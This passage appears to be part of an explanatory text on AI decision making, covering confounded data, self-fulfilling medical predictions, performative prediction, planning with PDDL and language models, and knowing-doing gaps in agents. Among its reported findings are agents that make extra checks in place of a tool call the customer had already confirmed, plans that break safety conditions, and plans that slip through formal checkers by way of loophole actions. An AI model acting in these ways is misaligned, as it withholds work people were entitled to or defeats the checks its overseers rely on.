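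They conclude from this that confounded data can be good enough, and sometimes better than experimental data. A company usually has many ordinary records and few experimental ones. A model trained on the ordinary records gives biased estimates that vary little from sample to sample. A model trained on a small experiment is right on average, but its estimates vary so much that any one of them may fall on the wrong side of the threshold. If the bias is small, or pushes the estimate away from the threshold, the biased model makes fewer mistakes.

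They illustrate this with data from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown ads to a random 85% of nearly 14 million users. One model estimated how much the ad raised each user's probability of buying. The other predicted only how likely each user was to buy without the ad, using data only from users who had not seen it. Targeting users with the second model worked at least as well as with the first at every level of spending. The ad seems to have most influenced people who were already likely to buy.

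The pumps have the same property. Those most likely to fail also gain most from service, so ranking them by unserviced risk would put them in the right order. But the bias in the raw comparison of serviced and unserviced pumps was large enough to turn a benefit of 13.8 points into an apparent harm of 3. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* defends effect estimation as a "safeguard" against such errors because it forces the analyst to state the assumptions on which a decision rests. The two positions can be combined. Fernández-Loría and Provost observe that evaluating a model takes far less experimental data than training one, so a company can train on cheap, confounded records and then run a small randomised trial to see whether the resulting decisions do any good. Without the trial, it can't tell whether the confounded data still lead to good decisions, as they did for Criteo, or mislead,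 as the raw pump totals did.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

The patients with the worst prognosis are sometimes the ones a treatment helps most, and choosing patients by prognosis alone then selects the wrong people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only those with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation even though they shorten life, so the hospital treats the patients who gain little and turns away those who would have benefited.

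An invented example shows why the usual checks miss this. Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. With treatment, 70% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours survive six months. Without treatment, only 30% of those with fast tumours do. The hospital treated everyone before it adopted the model but now treats only slow tumours, so 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die within six months. Meanwhile, the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks survivors above non-survivors (ties count half), rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the two groups, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would consider the project a success.

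van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting, with two groups of patients and a previous policy of treating either everyone or no one. A change in AUROC after the hospital starts to use the model can mean opposite things:

| New rule | Previous policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
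| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The top row is the ordinary case of giving a new preventive treatment to people at high risk. If the treatment works, fewer of them fall ill and the predictions look less accurate, so a hospital that withdrew the model for its falling accuracy would lose something useful. They also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has been of no use for decisions. If 30% of a group was going to have a heart attack, and 30% still does after doctors have acted on the prediction, the action made no difference to that group's heart attack rate.

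The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that a hospital has harmed patients in this way. But doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment the doctors expect to be futile. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some models caused harm while their accuracy rose, without extreme assumptions about the treatment.

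### Predictions that change their own data

The radiotherapy model changed the survival rates it was meant to predict. Perdomo and colleagues formalized this kind of feedback in 2020 as performative prediction. They write D(θ) for the data that arise once people act on a model with settings θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ). A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) would leave it unchanged. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes this as a fixed point at which predictions are calibrated against the outcomes of acting on them.

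There may be no such point if people act on a sharp threshold. For example, suppose pumps fail 25% of the time without service and 10% with it. The model predicts 25%, which is above 13.3%, so the company services them all and 10% fail. After retraining on that year's records, the model predicts 10%, so the company stops servicing them and 25% fail. This cycle repeats, so the forecast is always wrong for the year in which the company uses it.

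The company could end the cycle by servicing 78% of these pumps, picked at random. Then 13.3% would fail, as the model predicted, and neither the prediction nor the servicing rate would need to change. Yet this would cost about 19,600 a pump, while servicing all of them would cost 18,000. A prediction can therefore be stable and accurate even when the policy based on it is poor. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) contains a more extreme result, in which a predictor passes demanding calibration tests on the data it has shaped yet has the highest possible performative risk.

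The pump company can fix this fairly simply by recording which pumps it serviced and having the model predict the risk with and without servicing. Otherwise, last year's successful maintenance could look like evidence that the pumps never needed it. When a forecast influences people directly, as a published exam prediction might influence a pupil, the model should include the forecast itself as a cause of the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) does this by treating the launch of a predictive model as an intervention. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* is sceptical of technical fixes in general and recommends continuous involvement by the institutions concerned rather than a search for a stable point.

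### Whether a robust agent needs a causal model

A system may choose well without representing cause and effect, as long as its surroundings stay the same. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes in its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The model becomes exact as the regret goes to zero.

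The proof uses the agent's choices to infer probabilities in its environment. For example, suppose a tester is studying software that labels pumps as worn or sound. The tester runs the pumps with clean water with probability 1 − q and gritty water with probability q, tells the software these probabilities, and slowly raises q. At some value of q, the software switches from one label to the other. The two labels must be equally good on average at that value, which gives the tester an equation about the probabilities in the environment. With enough of these switching points, the tester can determine which variables cause which, and how strongly, among all the variables relevant to the agent's goal, including those the agent never observes.

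Several assumptions carry the result:

- The agent must do well under every "local" intervention on every variable in the environment, and under mixtures of them. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing it or shifting it by a set amount.
- The best choice must depend on the state of the environment, or the agent could ignore it.
- The agent's decision must not affect the part of the environment that determines how good the decision was.
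- A few finely balanced environments are exceptions, which is why the theorem holds for "almost all" decision problems.

No real system has passed a test as broad as the first assumption requires. Richens and Everitt expect agents with narrower robustness to contain some causal knowledge, though less of it. The third assumption is a bigger problem for a system that acts. Labelling a pump satisfies it, but servicing the pump doesn't, because the service changes the bearing. Richens and Everitt regard this assumption as a way to simplify the proofs and expect the theorem to hold without it.

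Later work partly supports them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that is good at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, which predicts the next state of the environment from the present state and an action. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly hidden environments and to less general agents.

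In these theorems, an agent has "learned" a causal model if an outsider could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. The agent need not contain or consult anything that looks like a diagram of causes. Good results on familiar cases aren't enough to infer that an agent has learned such a model, because the theorems apply only to agents that have already shown their robustness. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. If the water company's records left out wear, a larger network trained on the same records would have no better basis for predicting what happens when the servicing policy changes.

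### Correct calculations with the wrong goal

So far we have taken the costs as given, but a rough estimate of the failure cost is enough for the pump decision. Servicing a worn pump pays if a failure costs more than 8,000 / 0.30, or about 26,700, while servicing a sound one pays only if a failure costs more than 8,000 / 0.03, or about 266,700. Any estimate between those two figures leads to the right action for both kinds of pump.

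Suppose somebody enters only the pump's repair price, 20,000, as the cost of a failure and forgets the flooded street and the homes without water. The threshold becomes 8,000 / (0.6 × 20,000), or 67%. Even worn pumps fall below it, so the software services no pumps. Its causal estimates and arithmetic are correct, but the company pays 23,000 a pump in real costs when it could have paid 14,200.

A proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want, can do more damage than a wrong number. The company might tell the software to maximise the share of serviced pumps that get through the year. Sound pumps survive 98% of the time after a service and worn ones 80%, so the best policy by this measure is to service only the sound ones. That policy would cost 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 50,000 = 26,000 a pump, more than having no maintenance programme at all. Fernández-Loría and Provost give a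 commercial example, in which a firm wants profit but targets the customers whose purchases an offer increases most, who may not be the ones it makes money on.

Asking a person first works well when the software represents a fact as uncertain, such as whether a bearing is worn, but not when it treats a mistaken assumption as settled. If the cost of a failure is wrongly set at 20,000, no inspection result could make a service worthwhile, so the software would value an inspection at zero and never send a fitter.

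The company could instead give the software a range for the cost of a failure, such as 20,000 to 150,000, and have it refer the decision to an engineer whenever the best action changes within that range. It would refer a worn pump, for which the best action changes at 26,700, but not a sound one. The referral would point the engineer to the doubtful cost figure rather than to a bearing that everyone agrees is worn. This only works if somebody already doubts the figure. The proxy goal has no number to put a range around, so the best hope is that an engineer reading the list of proposed services notices that every pump on it is in good condition.

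### Testing the choices of scientific agents

Research agents face similar choices about whether they have enough evidence, which experiment to run next and when to involve a person. Most tests score only the finished work. In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to score each choice separately. Their benchmark, RD-Bench, has 2,000 cases across ten types of decision and four research fields. Each case describes the state of a project, including its hypotheses, experiments and evidence, and gives a short list of options.

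A small language model (0.6 billion parameters), trained on some of the fields and tested on another, chose the labelled answer in 89.4% of 500 cases. When the same model was trained and tested without most of the project's details, it scored 27.8%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much more capable general model, scored 36.4% with all the details but no training on the benchmark.

The small model can also return a set of options instead of a single answer. Zeng and colleagues built these sets with conformal prediction. This method uses a separate batch of cases to set a probability cutoff for dropping options, so that the set contains the labelled answer at a chosen rate, here 95%. On the test cases, the sets averaged 1.5 options and contained the labelled answer 97.1% of the time. Earlier researchers used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. An agent could likewise act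 when the set has one option and ask when it has several.

The labels are the weak point. A program generated the cases and labelled them by fixed rules, so a high score shows that a model has learned the rules, but not that the rules describe good research decisions. The one check that Zeng and colleagues report is discouraging. On 60 cases from an earlier version with three types of decision, another model that hadn't seen the labels agreed with them 25% of the time, compared with 23% for random choice. The model may have been poor at research decisions, or the labels may have been arbitrary, and the comparison can't show which.

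This matters most for decisions about involving people. On whether to ask the user for confirmation, the small model scored 100% and DeepSeek scored 50%, the same as chance. DeepSeek may have scored low only because it lacked the benchmark's private convention, rather than because it can't judge when to ask. The 97.1% has the same limitation, since it measures how often the sets contain the answer that the rule assigned.

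The benchmark has the same problem Hüllermeier raised about recommended therapies, that there is no true answer to compare a choice with. A simulation can provide one, because a tester can run the same project twice from the same starting point, once with each option, and see which turns out better.

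## Turning a choice into a plan

Suppose the water company's software has decided to service pump 1, which is worn but still running. Pump 2 is on standby at the same station. The software now has to work out which steps to take and in what order.

### States, actions and a goal

In classical planning, the simplest kind, the planner starts with complete information and every action does what it should. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a study of language models that plan for robots, writes such a problem as Π = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩:

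- F is the set of facts that can be true or false. The pump problem needs three: pump 1 is running, pump 2 is running, pump 1 is worn. A state is one combination of these, so there are eight states.
- A is the set of actions. Each has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which it makes true or false.
- I is the initial state: pump 1 running and worn, pump 2 off.
- G is the goal: pump 1 running and no longer worn.

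| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start a pump | The pump is off | The pump is running |
| Stop a pump | The pump is running | The pump is off |
| Service pump 1 | Pump 1 is off and worn | Pump 1 is no longer worn |

A planner is an algorithm that finds a sequence of actions leading from the initial state to one that satisfies the goal. The most direct method is to try every possible action from each state. At first, only two actions are possible, stopping pump 1 and starting pump 2. The planner works out the state each would produce, then repeats the process from those states, skipping any state it has already reached. In the third round, it reaches the goal with "stop pump 1, service it, restart it".

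Each extra fact doubles the number of states, so a station with 40 facts has about a trillion. Practical planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the promising ones first. Most of them read problems written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file describes the object types and actions, and another gives the initial state and the goal.

### Conditions that must always hold

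The three-step plan cuts off the town's water from the moment pump 1 stops until it restarts. The plan still meets the goal, which describes only the final state. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) distinguishes transient goals, which an agent reaches and can then set aside, from invariant goals, which it must always respect. He argues that an agent needs both, because an invariant goal prevents harm but produces no progress. For example, a station that never services anything keeps the water on for a while, but no maintenance gets done.

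The missing invariant is that at least one pump must be running in every state. It rules out the two of the eight states in which both pumps are off. Stopping pump 1 first would lead to one of them, so the only permitted first move is to start pump 2. The shortest plan now has four steps: start pump 2, stop pump 1, service pump 1, restart pump 1.

Planners could handle such conditions long before language models were used for planning. PDDL3, a version of PDDL that Gerevini and colleagues described in 2009, can express conditions on every state a plan passes through, such as a rule that no block may stand on a fragile one. It can also express deadlines. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) deals with problems in which a fact must become true within a set time, for example if the company needed pump 1 back within six hours.

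A planner that doesn't support PDDL3 can still solve these problems if a program rewrites them first. For the pumps, adding "the other pump is running" to the preconditions for stopping a pump is enough. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) uses a counter instead. Every dangerous action raises the counter, and the goal includes a limit on its final value, so a plan that includes a dangerous action fails even if it meets the rest of the goal.

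Searching every state also shows when no plan exists. If a fitter has dismantled pump 2, no first move is permitted, so the search ends at once and the company knows that it must hire a temporary pump or relax the condition. The result may no longer be certain if the problem includes quantities that change continuously, such as the pressure in the main. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) notes that such problems are undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle all of them. When a planner returns no plan for one of these problems, the task may be impossible or just hard to solve.

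Sarwar also built a tool for engineers who doubt a plan. If an engineer asks why the plan doesn't stop pump 1 first, a tool of this kind adds the requirement that pump 1 stop first, plans again, and compares the new result with the original plan. In the pump example, it would find no plan that meets this requirement, which would explain why the original plan doesn't stop pump 1 first.

### When an action may not work

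Real pumps don't always start. To plan for this, the software needs a probability for each possible result of an action and a way to compare whole courses of action. The Bellman equation provides the comparison:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')].

- V(s) is the value of state s, the best total reward the agent can expect from there on.
- R(s,a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. A cost counts as a negative reward.
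- P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s', and Σ adds up the results over all possible next states.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount. At 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much.
- maxₐ picks the action with the highest total.

The previous section put the average cost of a worn pump at 28,000 with a service and 50,000 without one. Suppose that pump 2 starts nine times out of ten, that repairing it costs 3,000 and makes it certain to start, and that stopping pump 1 with no other pump running costs 60,000. The job takes a day, so γ can be 1. The calculation runs backwards from the end:

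- If pump 2 is running, the software services pump 1, and V = −28,000.
- If pump 2 won't start, the software could stop pump 1 anyway (−88,000), leave it unserviced (−50,000), or have pump 2 repaired first (−31,000). The best of these gives V = −31,000.
- At the beginning, trying to start pump 2 gives 0.9 × (−28,000) + 0.1 × (−31,000) = −28,300, which beats leaving pump 1 alone.

The solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, whereas the classical planner produced a single list. Software that followed the four-step list without checking pump 2 would cost 34,000 on average, 5,700 more than the policy, because the list has no branch for the case in which pump 2 stays silent.

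The number of branches in a plan grows quickly. If every action has three possible results, a ten-step plan has 59,049 endings, most of which will never occur. The usual compromise is to plan for the likely case, take the first step, look at the result and plan again.

### Planning with a learned world model

Somebody had to supply the probabilities for the pump. Nobody can write down every way in which a cup might slide when a robot's hand touches it, so researchers train a world model on recordings instead. A robot can plan with such a model by repeating four steps:

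1. Generate many candidate sequences of actions.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence would lead.
3. Score each prediction by how close it comes to the goal, and keep the best sequence.
4. Carry out only its first action, observe the real result and return to step 1.

*Slot-JEPA* (2026) applies this to a robot arm. The goal is a picture of the finished task, and each action slightly changes the hand's position and angle and how far the gripper is open. Its world model represents a scene by its objects, while the earlier model V-JEPA 2.1 uses a grid of image patches. With at most 100 rounds of planning per attempt, Slot-JEPA succeeded in 86.1% of 108 cases of reaching, picking up, rotating and placing objects. V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 35.2%, and in none of the 30 placing cases. Replacing only the part of V-JEPA 2.1 that predicts the effects of actions raised its score to 58.3%,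 so better prediction alone accounted for nearly half the improvement.

People still did part of the planning in related systems. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports tests on physical arms in two laboratories, with ten trials per task. Averaged over both laboratories, the arms picked up and placed one object in 80% of trials and another in 65%. The arms worked towards three intermediate goals in turn, switching after a fixed number of steps, so the planner never had to determine that it must grasp an object before moving it. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), a researcher made the goal picture by putting the object into the grasping position by hand. Success generally rose with model size and fell with task complexity. *World Action Planner* (2026) automates more of this work by having a language model that also reads images choose actions with the help of predicted outcomes.

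This method has a weakness that classical search doesn't. The planner picks the sequence with the best predicted result out of many, and that prediction may be good only because of an error in the model. Taking only the first step limits the damage, provided this step does no harm by itself.

### What a capable agent must have learned

The robots above contain world models because their designers put them there. By the theorem in *General agents contain world models*, mentioned in the previous section, any agent that is good at enough multi-step goals must have learned one. Richens and colleagues also worked out how accurate it must be. They consider goals with up to n stages in a fixed order, and choices between such goals. On each one, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An outsider can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability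 P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If the chance P that pump 2 starts is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 for an agent that can handle 11 stages and 0.045 for one that can handle 101.

As in the proof of the causal-model theorem, a tester looks for the point at which the agent changes its choice. Here the agent must choose between two targets: pump 2 starts at most r times in 100 attempts, or it starts more than r times. The tester can tell from the agent's first action which target it has picked. A capable agent picks "more" when r is 50 and "at most" when r is 98. It switches near r = 90, so the tester can infer that the pump starts about 90% of the time.

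The multi-stage goals are essential. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can be perfect at goals due on the next step even though its choices contain no useful information about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

Like the causal-model theorem, this theorem doesn't show that the agent consults the model when it plans. It also doesn't require the agent to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, which the causal-model theorem does. And its guarantee is weak for rare events. If pump 2 catches fire in one start out of 1,000, the permitted error for the agent with 101 stages is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability of a fire, so the agent could treat a fire as impossible and still satisfy the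 theorem.

Its premise is demanding too. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that any imperfect agent that chooses by the present state and the goal alone will miss any fixed standard δ on some sufficiently long goal. They propose certifying one transition at a time. For δ below one half, the error for a certified transition is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

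which is 0.017 for the pump with 101 stages. This suits plans that depend on a single critical step, as the service depends on starting pump 2. However, their main algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so the company would first have to know how often pump 2 starts. The certificate would then confirm that the agent knows it as well.

### How language models plan

A language model can write the whole plan before a person or program starts carrying it out. This lets somebody check the plan first, but the plan won't change if something goes wrong along the way, such as a pump failing to start.

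It can also choose one step at a time, in the agent loop from the first section. The agent would then detect that pump 2 had failed to start. But if it had stopped pump 1 first, it would detect the failure only after the water was off.

A third arrangement is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in a 2024 position paper arguing that language models can't plan but can help with planning. The model proposes a complete plan, and external checkers test it and report any errors to the model. The model revises the plan, and the cycle repeats until every checker accepts it or the attempts run out. Even if the model is unreliable, an accepted plan is correct in every respect the checkers cover.

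Several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that language models were poor planners, failing at simple tasks, including puzzles with five blocks or fewer. Disguising the names of the actions and objects made nearly all the models fail, which suggested that they were matching familiar words rather than working through the problem.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that this had changed. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

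| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight disguised domains by their structure, so it may have remembered methods from its training. But the disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven both in those domains (from 104 to 97) and in the other four (from 141 to 134), so recognition can't explain most of its success.

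The totals hide large differences between types of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, LAMA, another classical planner, solved 34 and Gemini solved 16. A company that could afford both a language model and a classical planner would do well to run both. The classical planners typically needed seconds on one processor core, while the language models required clusters of specialised chips. A language model is also not guaranteed to find a plan when one exists, so the water company could not use its failure to decide whether to hire a temporary pump.

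The claim that language models can't plan is thus out of date for problems of this kind. But these problems came with a complete formal description, the actions always worked, and any plan that reached the goal counted as a success.

### Adding conditions

Planning becomes much harder for language models when the plan must also meet conditions along the way. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) adds such conditions to planning problems, for example that a door must stay locked throughout or that the agent must visit a certain room at some point. In one problem, where the agent has to reach a red ball, the conditions lengthen the shortest plan from four actions to 14 because the agent can no longer use the nearest door. The language models received each problem in plain English.

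OpenAI's o3 found a shortest possible plan for 76% of the block-stacking problems with one condition, 30% with three and none with ten. With ten conditions, most of the models failed to produce any working plan for most problems. They tried to pick up boxes they weren't facing, treated a door as empty floor, or ignored a condition.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Mantenoglou and colleagues chose conditions that made the shortest plan longer, so the test can't separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of plan length. Even so, a classical planner solved all of these problems after a program had rewritten the conditions as ordinary facts and preconditions. Generating, solving and checking a problem took about a tenth of the time a language model needed to attempt it.

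### What an external checker can catch

It seems sensible for a language model to propose plans and a conventional program to check them. *SLoSa* (2026) trains small language models to plan for robots and uses a checker that first tests whether each action is possible at its point in the plan. The checker tests the safety conditions only if the whole plan can run. "Stop, service, restart" passes the first test but fails the second, so the checker would classify it as a safety violation. SLoSa uses these results to select training examples, reward the model and grade it.

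Alternatively, the language model can translate a request into PDDL and leave the planning to a classical planner. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that feedback from the planner made such translations substantially more successful across thirteen domains. But the planner can't check whether the translation matches what the person wanted. If the model leaves out the condition on the water supply, the planner will return the three-step plan and the checker will accept it.

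A subtler mistake is to include the condition but also a way around it. In *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), several language models correct each other's PDDL. One of them has instructions to remove shortcuts that excuse a violation afterwards, such as optional penalty payments or an action that "pays" for a shortfall. In the pump problem, that could be an action called "compensate customers" that cancels the fact that the supply failed, so a plan that used it would pass every formal test.

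Checking a plan in advance also can't show that events will go as planned. *EvoPlan* (2026) therefore adds a second check, a measurable condition that the robot's actual movements must keep meeting while it carries out the plan. The water company could do the same by monitoring the pressure during the service.

### Whether planners neglect what must always hold

Sifakis calls planning the "Achilles' heel" of AI agents. He argues that current agents produce plans that are only sequences of actions, which suit booking a trip but not surroundings that change on their own. In his view, training by reward can achieve transient goals to some extent but can't account for invariant ones. A proper planner would treat the environment as an opponent and choose actions that preserve every invariant whatever the environment does, while keeping the goal within reach.

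This is too sweeping as a description of planning in general. PDDL3 planners have handled invariants for years, and *SLoSa*, *SafeGen-LLM* and *EvoPlan* build them into systems with language models. Agents that observe after each step and robots that replan after each movement don't follow a fixed sequence either.

Yet an agent that can revise its plan can still violate an invariant. If it stops pump 1 and then finds that pump 2 won't start, the water is already off by the time it replans. The world-model results don't show whether replanning protects invariants, because the success rates measure how often the arm reached its goal, not whether it knocked anything over on the way. The sharp decline in *LexiCon* fits Sifakis's complaint about language models, though the reservation about plan length still applies.

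His point about rewards is right for the standard method, as the Bellman equation shows. Suppose somebody sets the cost of cutting off the water at 2,000 instead of 60,000. When pump 2 won't start, stopping pump 1 anyway now costs 30,000 and repairing pump 2 first costs 31,000, so the best policy is to cut off the town. In the equation, the outage is one expense among others. But "can't account for" is too strong, because a designer can remove the forbidden action from the options over which the equation takes its maximum. To do that, the designer has to know which actions could lead to an outage.

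Sifakis's standard is hard to meet even for two pumps. Suppose a running pump can trip, or shut itself down, at any moment. While pump 1 is in pieces, nothing can replace pump 2 if it trips, so no plan can guarantee the supply. The four-step plan satisfied the condition only because the classical model did not include trips. If a pump trips once in 1,000 hours on average and the service takes six hours, the chance of an interruption is about 0.6%. With a hired third pump running alongside pump 2, a single trip would not interrupt the supply. The chance that both pumps trip during the service would be about 1 in 28,000, if they trip independently and nobody restarts them. A planner can calculate both figures, but the company has to decide whether the smaller risk is worth hiring the third pump.

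## When the conclusion is right and the action is wrong

A system can read its data correctly, work out what to do, and then do something else. Suppose the log at the pumping station shows that pump 2 failed to start. The agent answers no if an engineer asks whether pump 2 is running, but it still stops pump 1, which cuts off the water. Researchers call this failure to act on correct information or reasoning a knowing-doing gap. "Knowing" here means only that the system gives the right answer when asked, or writes out the right reasoning before it acts.

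The company has to tell this failure apart from a misreading because the two need different fixes. A clearer log would help only if the agent had misread the old one.

### Right working, greedy choice

An early measurement used bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, described a room with 5, 10 or 20 buttons to a language model. Each button gave a random reward around its own hidden average, and the model had 50 presses to collect as much as possible. To do well, it had to divide its presses between the best button so far and others that might be better. The study tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. These are now several generations old, so their scores don't describe current models.

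A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, scores each button by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks each time that button is pressed. An untried button has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before comparing them.

Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter model to write out this rule, calculate the scores and press the button with the highest one. Its working identified the right button 87% of the time. After correct working, however, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases and made a "greedy" choice in 58% (the paper's introduction gives 64%). A greedy choice was the highest-scoring button among those the model had already tried, when another button scored higher. Because an untried button has an infinite score until the model presses it, every greedy error meant passing over an untried button that the working had identified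 as best. The percentage also counts the same failure to try a new button many times, since the button keeps its infinite score on each turn that the model doesn't press it.

The models also acted greedily without the UCB instructions. In games with ten buttons, the two larger models tried 65% of the buttons on average and the smallest tried 40%. They tried few new buttons after the tenth press. When they had to answer without written reasoning, they tried only about 25%. A maintenance agent with this habit would keep hiring the first contractor who did a decent job.

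The smallest model also made a cruder error called frequency bias, repeating the action that occurs most often in the record even if its reward is low. To measure this, Schmied and colleagues added up to 100 repetitions of one action to the record. The smallest model then chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, and the largest did so 14% of the time. They suspect that the bias comes from pre-training, in which the model learned by imitating text.

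The researchers addressed this with reinforcement learning. The two smaller models played many games, and the training made them more likely to repeat the written reasoning and choices that led to higher payoffs. Afterwards, the share of the ten buttons that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When the record contained few repetitions, it chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but its bias towards that action remained strong when there were many repetitions. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%.

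These results show better exploration, but they don't directly show a smaller knowing-doing gap, because Schmied and colleagues ran the UCB calculation test on the largest model and trained the other two. Without training, the largest model came close to the UCB rule's results once a program made it try every button at the start. Evidently it could choose well among familiar options but was weak at trying new ones.

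### Asking about the facts and the action separately

Most agents don't play bandit games, and some of the newest produce no written reasoning to inspect. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested seventeen fast systems, including fourteen "System One" models. These models take a list of permitted actions and return a probability for each in a single pass, without writing any text. They typically took between 27 and 225 milliseconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for the reference model, GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

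The test consists of 19,663 moments from agents' tasks, including household chores in a text simulator, cooking games, customer service and coding. At each moment, the system gets the goal, the log so far and the permitted actions. It has to choose the next action and answer factual questions about the log, such as whether the last action succeeded or what the agent is holding. It does each of these separately, without seeing its other answers. In the simulators, an action counts as correct if it begins one of the shortest plans that the information in the log allows.

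The six most accurate systems took 73% to 85% of their wrong actions in states where they had answered every factual question correctly.

| System | States with all facts right | Share of wrong actions in those states | Error rate with all facts right | Error rate with a fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.3% | 85.2% | 10.5% | 29.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.8% | 80.9% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
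| Eikos-27B | 85.0% | 77.7% | 18.7% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.8% | 78.0% | 19.1% | 30.1% |
| Clef-27B | 83.3% | 76.0% | 20.4% | 32.2% |
| JEV | 83.3% | 73.1% | 20.8% | 38.1% |

Wrong actions were more common when a system misread a fact, but the headline figure doesn't show this without a baseline. GPT-6.1 Sol read every fact correctly in 94.3% of states, so if its wrong actions had nothing to do with reading, about 94.3% of them would have fallen in those states. Only 85.2% did, and it was nearly three times as likely to choose wrongly after getting a fact wrong. The other five systems also fell below their own baselines.

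Li and colleagues also stress that the share of mistakes made after a correct reading grows as systems become more accurate. This is partly arithmetic, since a system that rarely misreads a state has few chances to make mistakes after a misreading.

The number of wrong actions that perfect reading would prevent is more informative. If GPT-6.1 Sol chose wrongly in 10.5% of the states it misread, the same rate as in the states it read correctly, its total number of wrong actions would fall by about a tenth. By the same calculation, JEV's would fall by about an eighth. The states that a system misreads may also be harder in other ways, in which case better reading would help less. Most wrong actions therefore had some cause other than an error on the questions asked, though the headline percentage alone doesn't establish this.

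Li and colleagues searched the simulators exhaustively and found that many of the actions scored as wrong were as good as the accepted ones. Among GPT-6.1 Sol's errors after a correct reading, the share was 34% in the household simulator, 64% in a grid world and 96% in the cooking games. In 80% of its customer service errors, the model replied to the customer or rechecked a record instead of making the expected tool call, typically a change the customer had just confirmed. This caution counts as a failure in the scoring, but some companies might prefer it.

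All fourteen fast systems with reasonable accuracy and coverage read the facts correctly but chose the wrong action on the same 141 states, where no such overlap would be expected by chance. An overly strict answer key could explain some of this overlap but not all of it, because GPT-6.1 Sol chose an accepted action on 40% of these states.

Li and colleagues changed one field in a customer-service record so that the company's policy required a different tool call. JEV, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but they often failed to change their tool calls. In 83 matched comparisons, Clef changed its call only 22% of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B, the best of the four, did so 57% of the time.

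### When the facts settle the action

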